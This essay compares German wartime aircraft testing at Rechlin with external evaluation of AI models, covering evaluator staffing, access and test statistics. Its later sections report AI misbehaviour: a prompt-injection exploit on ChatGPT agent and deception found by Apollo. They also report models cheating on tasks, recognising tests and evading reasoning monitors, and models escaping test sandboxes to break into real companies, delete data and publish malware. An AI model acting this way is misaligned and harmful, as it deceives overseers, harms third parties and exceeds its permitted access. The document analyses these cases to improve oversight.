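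Messerschmitt told Francke that the firm had dealt with the known handling faults by lengthening the fuselage and fitting a balanced elevator, which takes less force to move. He said the station had already approved both changes, and that its own pilots and service pilots had found them satisfactory after a few flights. This is the manufacturer's account, so it's weak evidence of how thoroughly the station had tested the changes, but it shows how a maker could use a station's approval of a remedy to argue for the whole aircraft.

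The blog calls Francke the head of Rechlin, but Koos says he ran one department there in 1939. He may have been promoted, or the blog's description may be imprecise.

Francke later moved from state testing to Heinkel. *Korrespondenz, Protokolle, Aktenvermerke und Mitteilungen*, the Deutsches Museum's catalogue entry for a Heinkel company file from July to October 1944, links him with the firm's technical management and the development of the He 162 jet fighter. The file also contains comments on the aircraft from Messerschmitt, Heinkel's competitor, who had appealed to Francke as a state tester two years earlier. The entry does not date Francke's move, and nothing in it suggests that he favoured Heinkel while he worked for the state.

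The Focke-Wulf Fw 190 is a better example of the benefits of close cooperation. When it began service trials in 1941, its BMW engine overheated and sometimes caught fire. In March the Luftwaffe formed a trial squadron at Rechlin with men from a fighter wing. They spent months finding faults and testing fixes with engineers from the two manufacturers, and the ministry required about fifty changes before it accepted the fighter. Much of the credit seems to belong to these visiting service pilots and mechanics, as well as to Rechlin's permanent engineers.

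On a favourable reading of this history, testers who worked with designers learned things that no finished prototype would have revealed, and could get a fault corrected before it became expensive to fix. The Fw 190 supports this reading well. On a critical reading, the same testers later had to judge designs they had helped to shape. A station that had asked for a new cockpit would find it awkward to reject the result, and an engineer who might want a job with a manufacturer had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

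Both readings can be true of the same person, because they concern different decisions. Knowing the design helps a tester find faults and suggest remedies, but deciding whether an aircraft is good enough requires someone who won't be embarrassed if it is rejected. The Luftwaffe gave the stations both jobs. In December 1936, according to the Bundesarchiv, it made Rechlin and Travemünde responsible for development as well as technical testing.

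### Who works for the AI evaluators

AISI, the British institute, has built the largest government team of this kind. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, started much smaller. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up. The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most of them did not test models.

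Many of the leading evaluators gained their expertise at the companies. Geoffrey Irving led safety research at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on alignment (making models act as their designers intend), became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was also a researcher at OpenAI.

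The field is small enough that some of them had worked together. In 2018 Irving and Christiano wrote a paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. People also move from the evaluators to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

Pay makes it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for technical staff. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range was worth about $190,000 at the time. In the lowest band, a special allowance for technical talent made up nearly half of the total, because the ordinary civil service salary was only about £36,000. The ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Anthropic was advertising for research engineers at roughly $300,000 to more than $500,000, before any shares.

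The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because Anthropic's figures were for jobs in the United States, where salaries are higher. Some researchers also accept less money to work in the public interest. But an evaluator that pays a third of what its staff could earn elsewhere will probably lose some of them just as they become most useful.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

Governments already have rules for officials who come from industry or return to it. In the United States, federal employees may not take part in matters that affect a company in which they hold a substantial financial interest. New recruits must also normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises an exception. Without an exception, an expert hired from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models during the first year.

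British civil servants must declare their interests, and senior officials need permission for many outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. EU officials must report new jobs during the same period, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. The AI Act also requires experts on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests.

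These rules deal with money and employment, so they would have covered Francke's move to Heinkel, but not necessarily a tester who suggests a change to a product and later assesses it. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their ethical codes restrict auditors from checking their own work. An AI evaluator could do something similar by giving the final assessment to staff who had no part in advising the developer.

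Recruiting from the companies has another cost that no declaration of interests can remove. People who learned to test models in the same place may overlook the same faults. If the developer's team misses a share *p* of the serious flaws, the outside team misses a share *q*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both teams miss is

*pq* + ρ√[ *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*) ]

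Suppose two teams each miss 20% of the flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the flaws get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. Replacing the second team with an outside team that misses half of the flaws, but for reasons unrelated to the first team's, would lower that to 10%. In this invented example, the less skilled team adds more protection because it makes different mistakes.

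This is a reason to hire more widely, including from computer security, biology and other fields where the harm might occur, but not to prefer testers who know less. A team that misses 90% of the flaws would leave 18% undiscovered by both teams, even if its mistakes were unrelated to the developer's.

### A flaw that OpenAI had underestimated

In 2025 CAISI found such a flaw in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for a person. OpenAI reported that September that the center's staff had discovered two security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to.

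OpenAI's engineers first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's team bypassed those protections by combining ordinary software exploits with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of receiving the report.

The team succeeded because it combined expertise in software security and language models. A conventional security tester might have stopped at the software protections, and a language model specialist might not have known how to exploit the software. The case depends on OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a serious weakness in its product.

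AISI worked with OpenAI over a longer period on safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. The two sides then repeated the process. This resembles the work on the Fw 190, and it probably made the safeguards better than a single test at the end would have. It also gave AISI a part in designing the safeguards, so its later judgement of them would be more convincing if different staff made it.

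### What only the developer knows

An aircraft engineer could take a prototype apart and measure its wing, but a skilled outsider cannot learn the equivalent facts about an AI model just by using it. Some of the most important facts are about how the developer made the model.

| Knowledge | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Training data | To tell whether the model has already seen the test questions or descriptions of the test |
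| Training history | To learn which behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether that gave the model a reason to hide something |
| Earlier checkpoints, the copies saved during training | To find out when a behaviour appeared and what might have caused it |

In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version, either inside or outside the company. Anthropic separately found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set them up, and traced this partly to training examples it had accidentally left out. An outside team could observe the bad behaviour but had no means of discovering that those examples were missing.

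When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 later that year, it asked the company about such matters directly, including whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that might teach it to disguise its reasoning. The answers affected how far METR could trust the reasoning it read. METR needed expertise to ask the right questions, but it had to rely on OpenAI for the answers because it could not check them against the training records.

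Anthropic tested the value of this inside knowledge in an experiment published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

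Four teams and one artificial model are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes, and the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result still fits the other cases. The successful teams had not made the model, but they worked out what its training had done to it once they could examine the evidence. Outside experts can therefore replace much of a developer's judgement if the developer gives them the records they need.

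## Access to the product that will actually be used

Rechlin's engineers depended less on the makers' records than AI testers do, because they had the aircraft. The air ministry bought prototypes and had the firms deliver them to the station, where the staff could measure them, alter them and risk losing them. An outside tester of an AI model usually gets remote access to a model on the developer's computers, often for only a few days.

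### The contract for the He 177 V-1

In June 1937, long before it had built a He 177 bomber, Heinkel gave the ministry binding dates for the first prototype. The aircraft would be ready to fly on 1 June 1938 and would go to Rechlin three months later. Heinkel missed both dates, according to Koos, and the He 177 V-1 first flew in November 1939.

The ministry's belated order of 27 February 1940 required Heinkel to deliver the V-1 to Rechlin on the terms the firm had offered the previous April. The price was 1,357,000 Reichsmarks for the airframe without engines. Heinkel also had to replace the unprotected fuel tanks with protected ones, which brought the prototype a little closer to an aircraft fit for combat.

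Because the ministry owned the aircraft, it could damage or destroy them in testing. In September 1938 it had raised its order from three prototypes to six and added an airframe for engineers to break in strength tests. Engineers rebuilt the V-1's tail several times, glued woollen threads to it to see how the air flowed, and tried different propellers. On 3 October 1941 the pilot landed short during measurements at the maximum landing weight. The undercarriage broke, and the V-1 apparently never flew again.

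The pilot that day, Julius Schuck, worked for Heinkel. So more than a year and a half after the ministry's order, the company was still flying the V-1 despite the delivery clause.

### Prototypes, record-breakers and series aircraft

A station that owned a prototype still did not have the aircraft that crews would fly. Parsch (2001) notes in *German Military Aircraft Designations (1933-1945)* that a prototype's V number did not indicate which production version, if any, the aircraft represented.

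Because of the repeated changes to the nose, the He 177 prototypes differed from the production bomber and from one another. The V-1 prototype also lacked guns, whose positions add weight and drag, so its measured speed would probably have overstated the production bomber's. To save time, Heinkel tried some of the bomber's parts on other types, such as its landing flaps on a much smaller He 70. This could show that the flaps worked, but not how a heavy bomber would handle with them.

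The series aircraft also came from different factories. Heinkel's Rostock works built only the eight prototypes and 15 pre-production aircraft. A Heinkel plant at Oranienburg and the Arado company built another 20 pre-production aircraft and then the entire series.

A record-breaking aircraft was even less representative. The ministry used the letter R, for *Rekordflugzeug*, to designate an aircraft modified to break a record. In April 1939 the Messerschmitt pilot Fritz Wendel set a world speed record of 755 km/h in the Me 209 V-1, which was built for the record and had an engine that could deliver its full power only briefly. It was a separate design from the Luftwaffe's standard fighter, which reached about 570 km/h, but German publicity called it the Me 109R, suggesting that it was a version of that fighter.

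Engines needed a separate check once they went into production. A factory may cut gears less accurately than the workshop that made the first examples, or use a different alloy, and an engine can then fail even though its design passed every test. In about 1935 the station drew up an eleven-sheet test programme for this stage, Erprobungsstelle Rechlin's *Prüfprogramm für die Nachbaumusterprüfung für Flugmotoren der Luftwaffe* (1935). *Nachbau* means building to an existing design, and *Musterprüfung* means type test. Judging by the name, the programme was meant to check whether engines from a production line or a licensed factory were as good as the approved type.

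### What each kind of access reveals

Copies of an AI model do not vary in this way, because a computer can copy a model exactly. Differences come from the instructions, tools and filters that the developer puts around the model, and from any further training. A tester therefore needs to know which version of the model they are testing and how much of it they can inspect.

Two papers took up the second question. With black-box access, a tester can send a model questions and read the answers but can't see what happens inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that an audit needs more than this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that it is easy to repeat, carries less risk for the developer, and shows how the system itself behaves.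 The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

The table lists six kinds of access, based mainly on a classification by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | How the model behaves for customers, and some of the ways past its safeguards |
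| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals and filters |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a poor result came from inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) | Abilities that prompts alone do not bring out |
| Weights and internals | Hidden behaviour, and weaknesses that are hard to find from outside |
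| Training records | What dangerous material the model has learned from, and how much got past the developer's filters |

Access to a model's weights can help a tester find a backdoor. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase. A tester limited to queries has to guess the phrase, and there are far too many possibilities to try. With the weights, the tester can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use that to guide a search for the phrase, though the search may still fail.

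A tester who gets more access, such as a version without safeguards, still needs the simpler kinds, including access to the finished product. That version can't be used to test the safeguards, just as the unarmed V-1 couldn't be used to test the bomber's guns.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes: black-box access for a minor update, fine-tuning and partial access to internals for a large jump in capability, and full access for a model whose release depends on the result. Casper co-wrote the paper, so it develops the 2024 argument and does not independently support it.

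Anyone can get full access to an open-weight model by downloading it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. The three that METR produced without the developer's involvement all covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public. Outsiders can test the public version of a closed model after release, but any further access requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right to demand it.

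### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 METR got an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release, according to a copy of its report on the Longterm Wiki. Later that year Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

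Charnock and colleagues think that three weeks or less is usually too short for testers to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. In that time, testers can run the tests they already have and will mostly find obvious problems.

Evaluators got wider access in 2026. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

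For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its agent software and answered a questionnaire. This was more than evaluators typically received the year before, but METR still could not get a reliable measurement.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, but the model cheated too often for the result to mean much. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge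 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

More access to the model would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the test. METR said it lacked deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Without that access, METR could not establish whether future models were behaving better or had only become better at avoiding the company's monitoring.

Anthropic began to offer this kind of access in the autumn. In September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a plan for outside evaluators to work inside the company, observe models during training and talk to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see. In October the company gave METR staff similar access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's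 offices.

External reviews that autumn varied in access and depth, as two by METR show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also drew on extensive private data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

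### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about theft. Someone who can read enough of a model's internal calculations may be able to work out its design or, in extreme cases, recover some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Some information is dangerous in itself, such as a proven way to bypass a biological safeguard, and a model without safeguards could help a dishonest tester with a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release.

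One evaluator's experience supports the worry about theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

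This is a good reason for not sending a model's weights to an evaluator, but a weaker one for not letting the evaluator examine them. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets testers run approved kinds of analysis through a controlled connection.
- Testers read sensitive documents in a secure room on the developer's premises.
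- Temporary accounts give each tester only the information needed for the job, and a log records what they open.
- Cryptographic methods let a tester check a claim without seeing the data behind it, though these are still too slow and awkward for routine use on large models.

Secure access does not settle what testers may publish. METR staff saw a great deal of private evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had presented deep access as a substitute for publishing such information, with evaluators reporting their conclusions to the public. Readers then have to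 trust the evaluator's judgement, because they can check little of the evidence.

### How much a short test can establish

The rule that *n* clean runs still allow a failure rate of about 3/*n* comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

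(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses of the model would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs cannot establish that.

A rarer failure would probably not appear in the test. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses, 300 runs have a 26% chance of including at least one failure, yet a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

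The number of days limits *n* when each run is long. Suppose an agent needs 12 hours for a task and the tester can run 20 copies at once, which gives 40 runs a day. If the tester needs four days to get the software working, a week leaves three days for testing, or 120 runs. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.5%. Four weeks leave 24 days, or 960 runs, and the limit falls to about 0.3%. Four times as much time allows eight times as many runs because the preparation takes four days either way.

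Better access can sometimes replace repeated runs. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and some forms of access let testers see these probabilities. If a model would begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Yes" once in 10,000 tries, the tester can see that from a single query. Without the probabilities, the tester would need 10,000 tries on average to get one example. The method is less useful for a 12-hour agent task, because the task involves thousands of word choices, many of them harmless.

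### Models that change after the test

METR published its evaluation of the final GPT-5.6 Sol checkpoint on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. In August OpenAI issued another card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. This card has its own sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on safeguards, so OpenAI did not rely only on the earlier assessment. But METR's list of evaluations has no entry for the August update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes a similar update to the next generation in October.

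An update may make a model safer, but it also makes the earlier evidence less useful. Suppose a tester has 300 runs without a failure from the old version and 50 from the new one. If the update changed nothing relevant, all 350 runs count, and the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 0.9%. If the update may have changed the behaviour being tested, only the 50 new runs count, and the limit is about 6%.

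Safeguards can change separately from the model. OpenAI adjusted how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding in tests that they resisted jailbreaks less well. An evaluator who measured their resistance before that adjustment would have tested a version that was not available to customers.

Starting tests earlier creates a similar problem. The developer may still be training the model during the 20 business days that the EU code recommends, so a tester who gets more time may spend it on a version that never goes on sale. Testers could do the slow work on an early checkpoint, then repeat a fixed set of tests on the final version and after every significant update. The repeated tests would serve much the same purpose as Rechlin's check on series-built engines. The developer would also have to keep old versions available, so that testers could tell whether a different result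 came from a change in the model or in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

An aircraft flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed that its testers were checking whether it would agree with anything they said, and asked them to be honest about their intentions. The testers admitted the exercise was somewhat clumsy.

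In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can also learn during training to recognise tests, even if nobody intended it to.

The problem has grown with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. OpenAI had acknowledged in the earlier model's card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish.

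A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. But if the model does behave better when it recognises a test, the effect on the results can be large.

Let *d* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. If it otherwise fails as often as it does in ordinary use, at a rate *r*, the test will measure a rate of

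(1 − *d*) × *r*

With *d* at 80%, a model that fails in 5% of its ordinary uses would appear to fail in only 1%. Of 300 clean runs, only 60 would be evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 5%. Nobody knows *d* for a real model. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a rough estimate of it, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently.

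Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

METR thought that any worse tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model's cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI had itself reported other incidents. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to hide them. On this argument, a clean result could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its faults, and repeating the same test will not show which.

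More realistic tests should help, as should comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. An outside evaluator with access to the monitoring records could check whether the model behaves as well with customers as it did in the tests, but only after its release.

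## Testing before the commitment is made

Monitoring a model's behaviour with customers can expose a fault only after the developer has committed to the release. The air ministry had a similar problem with the Messerschmitt Me 210, the fighter-bomber whose repairs Willy Messerschmitt was defending to Carl Francke in March 1942. The ministry had ordered large numbers of the aircraft about a year before its first flight.

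### The Me 210

The ministry wanted a successor to Messerschmitt's Bf 110 heavy fighter that could also carry 1,000 kilograms of bombs and attack in a dive. According to the aviation writer Chris Goss, it ordered 2,000 aircraft in the autumn of 1938, before anyone had agreed on a design or flown a prototype. Schmoll's history of the aircraft, *Geheime Kommandosache!*, also gives 2,000. Rickard's *Messerschmitt Me 210* (2007) puts the order at 1,000 and calls it an unusual step. The smaller figure may come from the delivery plan, because Schmoll writes that the ministry wanted 1,000 aircraft in 1941 alone.

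Messerschmitt made the fuselage about 90 centimetres shorter than his designer, Waldemar Voigt, had planned. The first prototypes had slats, strips along the front of the wing that help an aircraft keep flying at low speed, but he left them out of the production version. The ministry agreed to this, if only to save money.

Hermann Wurster, a Messerschmitt test pilot, made the first flight on 2 September 1939, the day after Germany invaded Poland. After landing, he said the aircraft needed a longer fuselage. Messerschmitt objected that he would have to scrap tooling worth three million Reichsmarks. Other company pilots and the pilots from Rechlin kept criticising the handling, and Schmoll traces most of the trouble to the short fuselage.

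Messerschmitt therefore knew about the main fault from the first day of flight testing. A more skilled or more independent tester could hardly have found it sooner. But Messerschmitt could no longer correct it cheaply, because the firm had already built tooling for the short fuselage.

Schmoll cites a document of 15 July 1940 on the state of the tests. After ten months the V-1 prototype had flown 71 hours in 144 flights. The firm was giving the prototypes a new central tail, which presumably let it keep more of its tooling than a new fuselage would have. The elevator was still too heavy. Nobody had yet tried all the guns in the air or measured the aircraft's performance with its production engine. Even so, the firm treated the V-10 to V-16 as zero-series aircraft and built them entirely to production drawings.

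The Luftwaffe received its first two production Me 210s in early July 1941. Rickard reports serious losses from accidents even in the unit that was testing the aircraft. Messerschmitt eventually had to tell Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, that the Me 210 was not ready for service in its existing form. The ministry stopped production in March 1942, according to Schmoll, or on 14 April, according to Rickard.

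Thousands of workers were idle for weeks or went back to building the Bf 110. Rickard puts the firm's loss at 30 million Reichsmarks. Schmoll estimates that the Luftwaffe was 800 to 1,000 aircraft short for its summer offensive in the east.

The date of the halt is weak evidence of how bad the aircraft still was, because test aircraft with a longer fuselage and slats were already available. Schmoll calls the order to stop all work senseless. He suspects that Erhard Milch, who had taken over aircraft procurement after Ernst Udet's suicide in November 1941, was acting on an old grudge against Messerschmitt. Rickard agrees that slats improved the aircraft significantly, and production later resumed. The fix included the longer fuselage that Wurster had asked for in 1939.

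### Mass production of the He 177

The ministry also planned the He 177 bomber's mass production before a prototype existed. Koos reports that on 17 October 1938 it brought the start forward by six months, to July 1940, although the engines were already at least three months behind schedule. Three days later, Heinkel promised to have the first prototype ready by 30 March 1939, which would have left 15 months for flight testing before mass production began. The prototype first flew on 20 November 1939, leaving little more than seven months.

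Those months had to be enough to discover, among other things, that the tail surfaces were much too small. Any tooling built for the original tail would have been useless.

There was a case for overlapping the two stages. Preparing a factory for a new aircraft and testing the aircraft each take months, so doing both at once gets the aircraft into service sooner if the design is sound. Speed mattered in 1938 because the German government was preparing for war.

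Heinkel brought some of the testing forward from late 1938 by trying dive brakes, radiators and the bomber's double engine on other aircraft.

### When it pays to test first

A simple model shows what the ministry and its contractors had to weigh. Suppose that a product has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and that repairing it after the commitment costs *R*. Testing first reveals the flaw while it is still cheap to fix, but the delay costs *D*. Without the early test, the maker can expect to pay *pR* on average, so testing first pays when

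*pR* > *D*

Testing early is worth more when flaws are likely or expensive to repair, and less when time is valuable. Real tests miss some flaws. If the test finds the flaw with probability *s*, the left side becomes *spR*, so a test that catches half of the flaws is worth half as much as one that catches them all.

Messerschmitt faced a similar choice after the first flight, with the cost of new tooling in place of *D*. If new tooling would have cost about as much as the old, he could pay 3 million Reichsmarks for a longer fuselage or risk losing 30 million later. The change was worth making if the chance of that loss was more than 10%, and the chance was surely higher than that after Wurster's verdict.

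This calculation is rough, since the two figures come from different accounts. The 30 million probably includes losses that a longer fuselage would not have prevented, and the 3 million leaves out the delay. If the delay had cost another 6 million, the threshold would have been 30%. Messerschmitt's objection was also partly mistaken. He should have counted only the cost of new tooling and lost time, because keeping the short fuselage could not recover the money he had already spent on the old tooling.

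Testing after the commitment cannot avoid *R*, though it can limit the damage. The ministry stopped production when Messerschmitt had built a few hundred Me 210s, well short of 2,000. For those aircraft, the tests could only show what had gone wrong.

The maker does not always bear the whole cost of a flaw. The crews who died in Me 210 accidents did not appear in the firm's 30 million. If a flaw also does harm worth *H* to outsiders, society should want the early test when

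*p*(*R* + *H*) > *D*

In a hypothetical case, an AI model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Repairs after release would cost the developer $200 million, outsiders would lose another $300 million, and testing first would cost $30 million in delay. Testing would save the developer an expected $20 million, so it skips the test. Including outsiders' losses raises the expected saving to $50 million, which makes the test worthwhile for society. The developer would test only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 15%, but society would benefit from testing at anything above 6%. Between those figures, a developer that calculates correctly but counts only its own costs will test too little.

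Making the developer pay for part of the harm would narrow the gap. If it had to pay a share *L* of *H*, it would test when *p*(*R* + *LH*) > *D*. In the example, it would test if its share were above one third, because at one third of $300 million its expected saving equals the $30 million cost of the delay.

In the model, a delay harms the developer and society equally, which is rarely true. If customers go to a rival in the meantime, the developer loses money but society may lose very little. But a delay can also deprive people of something useful, such as an AI model that finds security flaws before criminals do. Which effect is larger varies from one AI model to the next.

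AI models also differ in how easily they can be repaired. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often correct it quickly, as OpenAI did when it fixed the ChatGPT agent vulnerabilities within one business day. When repairs are easy, the company has little reason of its own to test first, even if a single day of misuse could do great harm. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies, so some flaws cannot be repaired.

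### What an AI developer has already spent

Most outside tests begin when training is finished or nearly so. By then the developer has paid for the computing and the staff, and it may have planned its next products around the model. As with Messerschmitt's tooling, the money already spent should not affect the decision, but the company will be tempted to add a filter when the model needs retraining.

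Some company policies provide for earlier tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment among the usual provisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level requires safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

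OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the higher threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It chose to accept this delay before it had a finished product. Its largest planned run remained on hold, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

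Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also introduced automated monitoring of training runs and evaluations. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI went further that September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI conceded that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Testers can examine a model before its release, but a safety case for a training run has to address abilities the model does not have yet. It must therefore rest on earlier versions, smaller experiments and the security of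 the place where the model will train.

### Tests that reached real systems

That security had failed several times by then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities.

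Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR. The evaluation firm Irregular had built the test environments. All four incidents occurred in exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before release.

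| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 | It attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
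| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | It stopped when it realised that the target was real |

The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Their instructions set no limits on where they could search, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Nobody was watching closely enough to notice, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

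At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The investigators found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm in order to finish a task. They found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. The revised diagnosis matters because a company can quickly close a network connection, but a model's recklessness remains when the model is used internally or released.

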